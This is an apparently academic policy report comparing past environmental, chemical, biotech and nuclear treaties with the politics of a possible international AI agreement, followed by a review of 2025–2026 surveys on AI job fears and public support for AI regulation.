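The Montreal Protocol later covered methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil before planting. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs but became the main obstacle to ending methyl bromide use. The treaty, the country and the threat to the ozone layer were the same in both cases, and the main difference was who would gain and lose from a ban.

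In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, nearly 40 per cent of the world total. Tomato growers in Florida and strawberry growers in California used about half of the US amount. A ban would have helped the ozone layer a lot. By one estimate, each 10 per cent cut in emissions could help as much as ending CFC use three years earlier.

At first the United States wanted to phase out methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, faster than other countries, because its Clean Air Act required an early ban. American farmers objected that foreign growers could go on using the gas. In 1997 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most uses in industrialised countries by 2005. The United States moved its own deadline back to match, then asked for large exemptions.

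The companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, so they lacked DuPont's reason to support a ban. The treaty's technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses. Growers replied that switching would raise their costs and lose them customers to competitors, particularly in China and Europe. At least one economic study found that the eventual cost to growers would be a fraction of what the American government claimed in its applications.

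Exemptions were also easier to justify for methyl bromide than for CFCs. A country that wanted to keep using a CFC had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government had to show only that losing it would significantly disrupt a market. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty if other members refused its request. They reluctantly allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005. By 2009 the United States accounted for more than 90 per cent of all exemptions.

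Economic interest is the most convincing explanation for this difference, because American vulnerability to ozone loss had not fallen. Scientists reported record losses over the northern hemisphere in the 1990s. The growers made up a tiny part of the American economy, but they succeeded because the economic loss would fall on a few well-organised farmers while the benefit would be spread across the world. A measure of the country's total potential loss would not have shown this concentration.

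### Why the United States stayed out of Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so any 34 senators can block a treaty. Five months before the final negotiations, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The American delegation nevertheless accepted a text that did not meet these conditions.

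Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, asked 26 people how this had happened. They interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate negotiations or observed them closely. The interviewers first asked for each person's own view, and then read out three possible explanations:

- Other delegations thought that the Senate was bluffing, or that the president could overcome its opposition.
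- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- President Clinton and Vice President Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make them look committed to the climate.

The third explanation received the most support. Several interviewees said that the American delegation had held out for a modest target until Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible. This explanation also drew the strongest objections. Some pointed out that the administration kept looking for a version the Senate might accept, and others insisted that Clinton and Gore both cared deeply about the climate.

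The idea that the Senate was bluffing came second. One German interviewee recalled that most delegations had overestimated the president's power. Only the Germans gave notable support to the suggestion that Europe was content to go ahead without the United States. Many other interviewees said the delegations had considered American membership essential.

The interviewees were recalling events from about a decade earlier, and none came from a developing country. The interviews also provide more evidence about why the negotiators agreed to a treaty the Senate would not accept than about why the Senate opposed it. Hovi and colleagues note that senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states generally opposed carbon pricing. Economic interest therefore mattered, but mainly through the states with the most to lose.

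The Senate's other condition, that developing countries accept limits too, is harder to classify because it could reflect a wish for fairness, concern about losing jobs abroad or fear of strengthening China. When President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, he mentioned both the harm to the American economy and the exemption of China and India. Senators considering an AI treaty could raise the same two objections, and their votes would not show which mattered more.

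Kyoto also shows that a signature can be poor evidence of a country's willingness to accept limits. Clinton's government signed the treaty without a realistic plan for getting it through the Senate.

### Where AI fits in the table

A binding limit on training frontier models would divide countries roughly as follows. The columns show how dangerous each government thinks advanced AI is, because nobody has measured the danger.

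| | Government sees little danger | Government sees great danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Low compliance cost** | Bystanders: dependent states that mainly want access to AI | Pushers: dependent states that fear a catastrophe |
| **High compliance cost** | Draggers: producer states that doubt the danger | Intermediates: producer states that fear it |

Taiwan and South Korea would join the producer states in the bottom row if the limit also reduced data centre construction. Most other countries would be in the top row, so under the theory the strongest demands for a treaty would come from countries that can contribute little restraint themselves.

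The type of agreement matters as much as the country. A declaration about shared testing costs almost nothing, so every government belongs in the top row and economic interests should hardly affect who signs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta similarly note that their method becomes less reliable when countries differ little in vulnerability or cost. They also expect that a dragger may sign a treaty to get money or influence later negotiations, then do little to comply. Signatures on weak AI agreements are therefore poor evidence for or against the theory.

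One difference between AI and the pollution cases is that governments disagree about whether the worst harm will happen at all. German foresters could count damaged trees, and satellites could map the ozone hole, but a loss of control over AI may give no comparable warning. Governments could continue to believe they face little risk until it was too late to act. A frightening incident might also quickly convince many of them that they are vulnerable, as news about its forests convinced West Germany, even if experts still disagreed about the cause.

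The countries that gain most from AI may also be as vulnerable as any other. Britain benefited from burning coal while much of the sulphur fell on Scandinavia. But if an American or Chinese company lost control of a very powerful AI system, its own country would be in danger too. A producer state that accepted this would be an intermediate, and the theory predicts little about how intermediates will act. The United States was an intermediate on ozone and ended up supporting deep cuts, but by then its largest CFC producer had substitutes to sell.

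AI companies would have no obvious substitute product to sell during a pause in development. DuPont could close its CFC plants and sell customers a more expensive chemical for the same refrigerators. An AI company could keep selling its existing models, but the pause would not create a market for a new product it could sell, and its competitors would have time to catch up. Selling models is also the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs brought in 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Some AI companies ask for regulation, but rules on testing or reporting would let them continue to develop better models. A pause would leave them closer to the position of the methyl bromide producers, who had no substitute to sell.

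## Treaties on modified crops, chemical weapons and nuclear technology

Companies found substitutes for CFCs, and power stations could filter the sulphur out of their smoke. Similar solutions are harder to apply to AI because many governments want as much of it as they can get. Treaties on genetically modified crops, chemical weapons and nuclear technology are a closer comparison, because countries both wanted to use these technologies and feared them. Trade interests largely decided which side countries took on modified crops. Trade interests also helped to get a ban on chemical weapons through the US Senate, though the United States had already decided to give those weapons up. They affected the terms of the nuclear weapons treaty more than its membership.

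### The Cartagena Protocol on modified crops

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000 to regulate trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds and grain. Falkner (2000) reports in *Regulating biotech trade* that the area planted with modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. Most developing countries had no agency able to judge whether the crops were safe, and they wanted a treaty that would help them check imports and refuse them.

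Six countries that exported modified crops (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) wanted as little regulation as possible. They became known as the Miami Group, after the city where they first met in the summer of 1998, according to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000). They argued that the treaty should cover only living organisms and leave the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in force. The United States read those rules as requiring a country that blocks an import on health grounds to supply the scientific proof. The European Union wanted importers to be able to refuse a crop while the science was still uncertain. Developing countries also wanted the treaty to cover food and other products made from modified crops.

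The main commercial dispute was over grain. Under the treaty's central procedure, an exporter must describe a modified organism and get the importing country's approval before the first shipment. Hardly anyone objected to this rule for seeds that farmers would plant. But the bulk of the Miami Group's modified exports was soya, maize and canola for food, animal feed or processing, according to SUNS (2000), a trade news bulletin. The group said that such grain posed no significant threat to the environment, and warned that exporters would have to rebuild their storage and transport systems to keep modified and ordinary crops apart.

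Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed over these issues in February 1999, after the American delegation decided that no deal was better than a bad one. Eleven months later, in Montreal, the governments agreed on a lighter procedure for commodities. A government that approves a modified crop for sale at home must report the approval to a shared database, and exporters must declare that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. Importing countries can still refuse the shipment, even when the science is uncertain. The negotiators never settled whether WTO rules would override the protocol. Its preamble states that it does not change countries' existing rights, but also that it is not subordinate to other agreements.

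The protocol came into force in September 2003, after 50 ratifications. Uruguay ratified it in 2011, having already drafted a national safety system with money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. *Uruguay ratifies Cartagena Protocol* (2011) quotes a UN official who pointed out that membership would let the country participate fully in later decisions. At least three of the six exporters have stayed out. Argentina signed in May 2000 but did not ratify, and neither Argentina nor Australia appears in the July 2026 list of members kept by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States never ratified that convention, the protocol's parent treaty, mainly because of resistance in Congress, but it led the exporters during the talks even though it attended as an observer.

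The members of the Miami Group all exported modified crops. Military alliances can't explain who took which side, since the United States and Canada opposed most of their NATO allies. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American protection, joined Mexico, Norway and Switzerland in a separate Compromise Group. European governments also became less cautious when their own companies had something to lose. They joined the United States in opposing a treaty that covered every product of genetic engineering, and Falkner notes that industrial countries were especially keen to protect their drug companies. The final text exempts medicines for people if another international agreement covers them.

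However, beliefs about the danger divided countries in much the same way. After mad cow disease and other food scares, many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food, while North Americans were more willing to accept modified crops. The European Union began requiring step-by-step approval in 1990, when farmers were not yet growing the crops on a commercial scale, so its caution did not begin as a trade tactic. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, concluded that "the real battle was over trade, not biosafety". The exporters' behaviour fits that conclusion well, but a government that believed modified grain was harmless would have fought for the same exemption.

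### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. Because ordinary factories can make many of the ingredients, it also allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The largest American chemical companies nevertheless campaigned for the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force, and the United States became the 75th country to ratify.

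The companies supported the treaty partly because they had helped to write its rules. In testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Frederick Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said the association had worked on the treaty for close to 20 years and had repeatedly tested the inspection procedures. Its top priority was to protect trade secrets. The government expected that about 2,000 American plants would have to report to the inspectors. More than 90 per cent of them would only fill in a three-page form with their location and approximate output, and about 200 would be open to inspection.

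The companies also stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how directly they lead to weapons and how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but which can also be turned into mustard gas, according to *Controlled Chemicals* from the OPCW, the convention's inspection body. Starting three years after the convention came into force, members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other. Before selling the more common Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, an exporter must get a certificate from that country's government that the buyer will use them peacefully. American negotiators had insisted on these restrictions under Presidents Reagan and Bush to put pressure on countries that refused to join, but by 1997 the restrictions threatened American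 companies.

The chemical industry's best-known estimate was that staying out of the treaty would cost it $600 million a year. One senator put the industry's exports at $60 billion (Congressional Record, 1997), which would make the loss about 1 per cent of them. *Important Questions Remain* (RPC, 1997), by a Republican policy committee, replied that the industry's latest upper estimate was only $227 million, or 0.38 per cent of chemical exports. The industry thought that up to $426 million of imports might also be affected. Together these come to $653 million, so the $600 million estimate may have counted both exports and imports. The committee argued that American factories could make most of the missing imports.

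The large companies expected joining to cost them so little that a possible loss of 1 per cent or less could decide the industry's position on the treaty, which a loss that small would not usually do. They did not make chemical weapons, and they already had staff to deal with regulators. They also worried about their reputation, and 53 chief executives warned that staying out could endanger the industry's position as the world's preferred supplier.

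Some smaller companies expected the treaty to harm them more. An executive from Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, feared that inspectors could learn its production methods from the layout of its equipment. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a practice inspection at a rocket propellant factory, where samples taken outside the building revealed the secret ingredients and details of the process. A Commerce Department official replied that the government would agree with each company in advance on what inspectors could see. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, argued that large firms would cope with the rules much better than small ones. In his view, large firms' ability to deal with governments already helped to keep smaller competitors out of the market.

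Opponents had a less flattering explanation for the industry's support. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful, and the Commerce Department official testified that American export controls would stay in place. In both explanations the industry acts partly for profit, but they have different implications for whether the treaty would reduce the danger.

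Security better explains why the United States wanted the convention at all. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and begin destroying the existing stock. Joining therefore required the country to give up nothing more militarily, and it obliged other members to disarm too. The opponents' main arguments were also about security. Four former defence secretaries, including Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, warned that inspectors could not detect cheating and that the most dangerous governments would stay out. Cheney added that the treaty's promises to share chemical technology could spread the weapons faster. Supporters won over some doubters with 28 conditions, including one that required a search warrant whenever a company refused to let inspectors in.

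Trade interests therefore explain why the industry most affected by the convention supported it, but not why three American presidents pursued it or why 26 senators voted against it. If Congress had still wanted to make chemical weapons, the risk of losing $600 million in trade would probably not have changed its mind.

### Nuclear inspections and civil industry

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and records used to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III, as printed in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969), requires these safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons.

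Countries with growing nuclear industries complained that this would put them at a disadvantage. According to a history published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the restrictions were especially hard for West Germany, Japan and Italy to accept. Critics of the draft feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and they wanted the civil plants of the nuclear powers to be open to inspection too. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the American State Department's intelligence office, reported that West Germans also expected some inspectors to come from Communist countries, and feared that the Soviet Union would make accusations about their civil programme to hold back their research and industry.

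The treaty's sponsors made three concessions on these points:

- **Regional inspections.** Members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, already had their own inspectors and did not want a second set. In September 1967 American and Soviet negotiators discussed letting countries make agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other states", according to the U.S. Department of State. The final treaty has similar wording, which allowed the Euratom countries to negotiate as a group.
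- **Inspections in the nuclear powers.** In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct importance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. The offers were voluntary and did nothing to limit either country's weapons, but they answered the complaint that only their competitors would have to admit inspectors.
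- **Peaceful technology.** Article IV recognises every member's right to civil nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. This was a side payment in technology, and some proposals for AI copy it. It probably cost the suppliers little, because countries that received nuclear technology could also become customers for reactors and fuel.

Concessions on trade were not enough to persuade West Germany. An American briefing paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced all of West Germany's objections to "one basic unspoken consideration", that the country did not want to give up access to nuclear arms permanently while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. It had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons itself, so the treaty took away a possible future bargaining counter more than any existing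 programme. The paper was an American judgement about German leaders' unstated motives, and officials in Washington had an interest in playing down the industrial complaints. But they took those complaints seriously enough to add several West German suggestions to the draft treaty, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

The timing of West Germany's signature supports the American judgement. The concessions on inspection were in place when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but Kurt Kiesinger's government did not sign. Many conservatives feared that the treaty would leave the country defenceless against Moscow. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and West Germany signed the following month, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The country's nuclear industry had much the same interests before and after the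 election, so the change of government better explains the decision.

The alliance with the United States also made signing easier. American nuclear weapons were stationed in West Germany, and Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet negotiators worded the treaty's first two articles so that NATO could keep such arrangements. West Germany could give up the option of building its own nuclear weapons without losing American protection. Japan, which also had American protection, signed in February 1970 but did not ratify until 1976.

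Countries that refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly gave reasons unrelated to trade. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. Pakistan would not join without India. Brazil saw the treaty as an insult to its sovereignty. It also objected on economic grounds, because it hoped to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes and the treaty prohibited this. Argentina and Chile then held back because Brazil had.

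### Which of these features AI shares

Three treaties can't establish a general rule, but they differ in ways that help to explain when economic exposure was decisive:

| | Modified crops | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what companies sell | Heavy for crop exporters | Light | Light for civil industry | Light for shared testing, heavy for a pause |
| Military value of what countries give up | None | Low for the United States by 1997 | High | Potentially high |
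| What members can deny outsiders | Little | Some chemicals | Some nuclear technology and materials | Advanced chips |
| Risk to trade secrets | Low | High | High | High |

Economic exposure was the main influence on countries' positions on modified crops. The treaty threatened a product that exporters were already selling, and no country's defence depended on the result. A pause in AI development would also threaten sales, but governments want AI for their armed forces and intelligence services as well. For the United States and China, the nuclear talks are therefore a better guide than the crop talks. They suggest that concessions on trade and inspection could remove some objections to an AI treaty but would not be enough to persuade either country to sign. West Germany also had a stronger ally that was willing to protect it after it gave up its nuclear option, whereas the United States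 and China have no stronger ally to protect them.

AI companies might cooperate, as the chemical manufacturers did, if an agreement banned something they do not sell, such as help with making biological weapons, and spared most of their business from inspection. They could also gain from rules that smaller competitors found harder to follow. A pause would give them no such reason to cooperate.

Inspections could be a bigger obstacle for AI than they were for chemicals. A company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and inspectors checking for banned development might need to know something about them. Monitoring chips instead of models could reduce this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be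 busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Belfield also proposes a rule much like the trade ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries would need a certified system for regulating frontier AI before they could import advanced chips. He notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Losing access to chips would be a strong threat to a dependent state that wanted its own data centres, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

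The Cartagena Protocol suggests what countries could do if the largest producer refused to join an AI safety agreement. The protocol came into force without the United States because importing countries could apply it to American grain at their own ports. Governments that buy AI services could agree to refuse models that haven't passed certain tests, and American or Chinese developers would have to comply or lose those customers. But a model can be dangerous before anyone exports it, and importers would have no power over what a company trains and uses at home.

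## Surveys on job fears and support for AI rules

Voters' fears helped change West Germany's position on sulphur controls. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI could put similar pressure on their governments. But this pressure would lead to a safety agreement only if workers wanted limits on AI rather than help finding new work, and wanted other countries to accept the same limits. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that people in some rich, highly exposed countries expect AI to destroy jobs. Yet people's occupations hardly predict whether they want AI regulated, and international agreements about AI and jobs are less popular than agreements about personal data.

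### Job fears in rich and poor countries

People in rich countries, where more workers are exposed to AI, tend to be more pessimistic about it. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (GZERO Media, 2026). Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think AI would make society worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports a similar gap. In advanced economies, 38 per cent of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 37 per cent thought the opposite. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater.

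Expectations about jobs do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The survey is included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs. More than 60 per cent of people in Nigeria, Mexico and India expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed, but so did more than 60 per cent in rich Japan and South Korea. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71 per cent of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier.

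People are more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs overall than to worry about their own. When YouGov polled nine Western countries in August 2025, the most common view in each, held by 45 to 66 per cent, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Among people in work, 16 to 27 per cent were worried about their current job. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, 11 per cent thought it very likely that AI would replace their job within five years, and 56 per cent thought it unlikely.

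The widest survey, by Gallup International (unrelated to the American company Gallup), questioned more than 60,000 people in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. Worldwide, 36 per cent were worried that AI could replace their job and 46 per cent were not. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reported that South-East Asia was one of the most worried regions. Yet in the 30-country Ipsos survey, people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were among the most optimistic about AI, and more of them were excited than nervous. Many South-East Asians may think that AI will be good for their country but bad for their own job. A government in the region could therefore cite public opinion to justify either speeding up AI or protecting workers from it.

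Exposure also explains little of the difference among Western countries. YouGov asked how AI had affected job security so far and subtracted negative answers from positive ones. Britain scored −56, Italy +6 and Spain +10. Americans, Canadians and Australians were also more negative than western Europeans on most questions. These countries have fairly similar economies, so the wide gap suggests that the news people read, or the politics they are used to, affects their fears at least as much as their work does.

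### National answers beside exposure

The table below compares IMF figures on AI exposure with answers to three survey questions, for the four surveyed countries that have published IMF figures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other two columns are Ipsos results from the AI Index. They show the share of people who thought it more important to protect industries through regulation than to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, and the share who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

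| | Workers highly exposed | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Protecting industries matters more | Trust government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | almost 70% | 5.54 | 46% | 39% |
| United States | about 60% | 5.40 | 44% | 31% |
| Brazil | 41% | 5.28 | 38% | 48% |
| India | 26% | 4.77 | 54% | 65% |

Support for regulation in general rises with exposure across these four countries. But Indians, the least exposed, were the most likely to put protecting industries first, which is closer to what a worried worker would want. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about exposure depending on which column they used.

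The Indian average of 4.77 may also be too low. In India, 53 per cent of respondents failed a trick question meant to check whether they were reading carefully, the highest share of any country. Careless answers tend to pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Chinese workers are less exposed than American ones, yet China's average of 5.59 was the highest of the seven. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the survey higher than others did, so China's average may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

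Singapore, a rich country that tops the IMF's preparedness index, fits poorly with the hypothesis that exposure to AI makes people fearful. Singaporeans are among the most hopeful about AI's effect on jobs, and 81 per cent trust their government to regulate it, the highest share in the Ipsos survey. Trust might explain their optimism, because people who expect the state to look after them have less to fear from losing a job. They are not against rules, however, since 47 per cent put protecting industries first, slightly more than in the United States.

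Only a third of Japanese people put protecting industries first. Trust can't explain this, because only 32 per cent have confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI responsibly, almost as few as in the United States. The Japanese government has promoted AI as a substitute for foreign workers, and a country that is short of labour may welcome a technology that reduces the need for it. The share who put protecting industries first was 30 per cent in South Korea, where exports of memory chips have soared, but it was 29 per cent in Nigeria, which has no comparable chip industry, so the South Korean figure is weak evidence that economic interest shapes these views.

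Comparisons like these are still rough. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet. To fill this gap, Gallup is asking the same questions in more than 140 countries during 2026. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach too many young, urban and educated people, who may have the most to gain from AI. This could exaggerate optimism in countries such as Nigeria and India, although the national differences in the University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education.

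### Whether exposed workers want more rules

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. If job exposure created demand for rules, office workers whose tasks AI can do should want more regulation than builders or pensioners. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant difference in support between professionals and managers, other skilled office workers, manual workers and people without jobs. The categories are broad and don't separate jobs that AI may help from jobs it may replace, so a finer measure might still show a difference. But the result doesn't support the idea that the most exposed workers want regulation most.

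Age has a clearer effect. Support for regulation rose with age across the seven countries, which is not what we would expect if job fears drove that support, since most people over 65 have retired and cannot lose a job to AI. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states, which the AI Index also reports, 51 per cent of people aged 65 or over thought that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 38 per cent of those under 30.

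Workers' fears also don't closely follow economists' exposure scores. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025. In Britain, 58 per cent of people who considered themselves working class saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, against 32 per cent of the middle and upper classes. Yet by the IMF's measure, professionals and office staff are much more exposed than craft workers and machine operators. The pattern makes more sense if people are thinking about whether AI will complement their work, because many professionals can expect it to help them. The gap was slightly wider between Britons who did not use AI, 48 per cent of whom felt threatened, and those who did, at 21 per cent. The survey can't show whether using AI reduces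 fear or whether less fearful people are more willing to use it.

One group in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the workers most likely to gain from AI, did answer as its economic interest would suggest. These people had high incomes, a good education and a professional or managerial job. They still preferred safety to innovation, but by about 8.5 percentage points less than people with none of these advantages. Even so, support for regulation generally rose with income and education, and this group was keener than others for governments rather than companies to write the rules.

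Perceived danger predicted attitudes better than occupation did. People who saw AI as a risk to society put safety first more often and supported regulation more. This favours the view that fear drives demand for rules, but it doesn't rule out economic motives, because someone who calls AI a risk to society may be thinking about unemployment. Those who expected AI to affect them badly at work also had a stronger preference for safety. People's expectations for themselves seem to matter, even if those expectations have little to do with their occupation.

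The surveys contain less evidence that people fear catastrophe. When YouGov asked people in its nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9 to 16 per cent included AI or robots, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war. By June 2026, many people in Public First's survey described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that this fear has grown.

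### An experiment on which AI systems to ban

People who fear for their jobs may also dislike AI for other reasons, so ordinary surveys can't show whether the prospect of losing jobs causes people to want limits on AI. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) used a conjoint experiment to separate the effect of job losses from those other reasons. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options whose features the researcher has set at random.

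Each of Ehret's 932 participants, in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, saw five pairs of algorithms. They had to say which of each pair the government should prohibit. Seven features varied:

- how likely the algorithm was to put the participant, and people like the participant, out of work
- whether it created new jobs, and for whom
- whether it collected personal data without consent
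- whether it discriminated
- how easy it was to understand
- whether it made choices between people and things
- where it would be used, for example in a factory or a court

Suppose one algorithm threatens jobs but collects data only with permission, while the other is safe for jobs but collects data secretly. A single choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. But over thousands of random pairs, the algorithms that threaten jobs are on average the same as the others in every other respect, so any difference in how often people ban them must come from the threat to jobs.

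The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would ban an algorithm. The comparison is with an algorithm that posed no risk of unemployment, created no jobs, or lacked the moral fault in question.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
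| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk. Chile's figure for data collection and the Chinese and Indian figures for discrimination are too small to distinguish from zero.)

The threat of unemployment made people in all five countries more willing to ban an algorithm, and the promise of new jobs made them less willing. The two effects were about the same size in most countries, even though the unemployment would affect people like the participant and the new jobs would go to society in general. A government that could promise new jobs might therefore face much less demand for limits.

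Moral objections varied more between countries than economic ones. Germans were more likely than average to want to ban a secretive, discriminatory and incomprehensible algorithm, even if it created jobs and threatened none. They were less likely than average to want to ban a transparent, fair and understandable one that eliminated jobs and created none. People in India and China were less willing than average to ban an algorithm only if it was transparent, fair and understandable and also created jobs without threatening any. This is weak evidence that economic effects matter relatively more in poorer countries, where fewer workers are exposed to AI.

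Ehret also sorted participants by the skills their occupations required, and found that skills made no difference to how they reacted to unemployment or new jobs. Exposure could still matter, because the experiment told people outright that their jobs were in danger, and so shows how workers might react once they believed that, whatever their occupation. Participants also had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so the results show which kinds of AI people dislike most but not whether they would choose to ban any. The data date from 2019, before ChatGPT, and come from fewer than 200 people per country on average. The Indian group was 70 per cent male and mostly urban and educated.

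### What people want when AI takes jobs

People who worry about losing work to AI can favour remedies other than limits on the technology. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compared reactions to AI with reactions to offshoring, the transfer of work to other countries. They surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Each participant saw four economic scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 per cent more jobs in data science. Participants then rated their support for several policies from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour).

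Retraining was the most popular remedy, with an average score of about 4. *The Coming AI Backlash*, the same researchers' article in Foreign Affairs, reports that regulation came second and higher social spending third. Limits on immigration scored 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, restricting immigration scored 4.0, higher than even retraining. In discussing a related study of American workers, the researchers add that hardly anyone wants to slow AI itself. These voters ranked job losses above every other worry about AI, including its military use, but most of the policies they wanted would not restrict the development of better models.

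Job losses could even make international agreements harder to reach. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found in a 2016 national survey that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration. It argues that people blame foreigners for losses that machines cause. An AI treaty differs from a trade agreement, and the survey is ten years old, but workers who blame other countries for their troubles are unlikely to welcome a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres.

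### Opinion on international agreements

Researchers have asked about international rules directly in two large experiments. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Participants compared pairs of proposed agreements that differed in how many countries belonged (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, how members would enforce the rules and what the rules covered. They preferred agreements with many members, leadership by the United Nations and some means of enforcement.

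People most often named job losses and autonomous weapons as their greatest concern about AI. But they gave more support to agreements protecting personal data than to one about job displacement. If job fears created demand for treaties, the agreement about jobs should have been among the most popular. Gallego and colleagues don't know why data protection won more support, but suggest that people may think international rules work better for privacy. That would be reasonable, because a treaty can more easily forbid companies to share data than stop them replacing staff.

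In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, participants chose between proposals that differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that promoted safety than one that promoted innovation, but only about 3 points more likely to choose international rules than national ones.

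British, German, Brazilian, Indian and South African participants preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. Exposure does not explain this division, because the British are highly exposed and Indians are not, yet both preferred international rules. Whether a country builds the leading models explains the division much better. People in countries that build them may not want other countries to limit an industry in which their own is ahead. Security concerns are an equally plausible explanation, since the Chinese preference for national rules was strong when the question was about AI in warfare.

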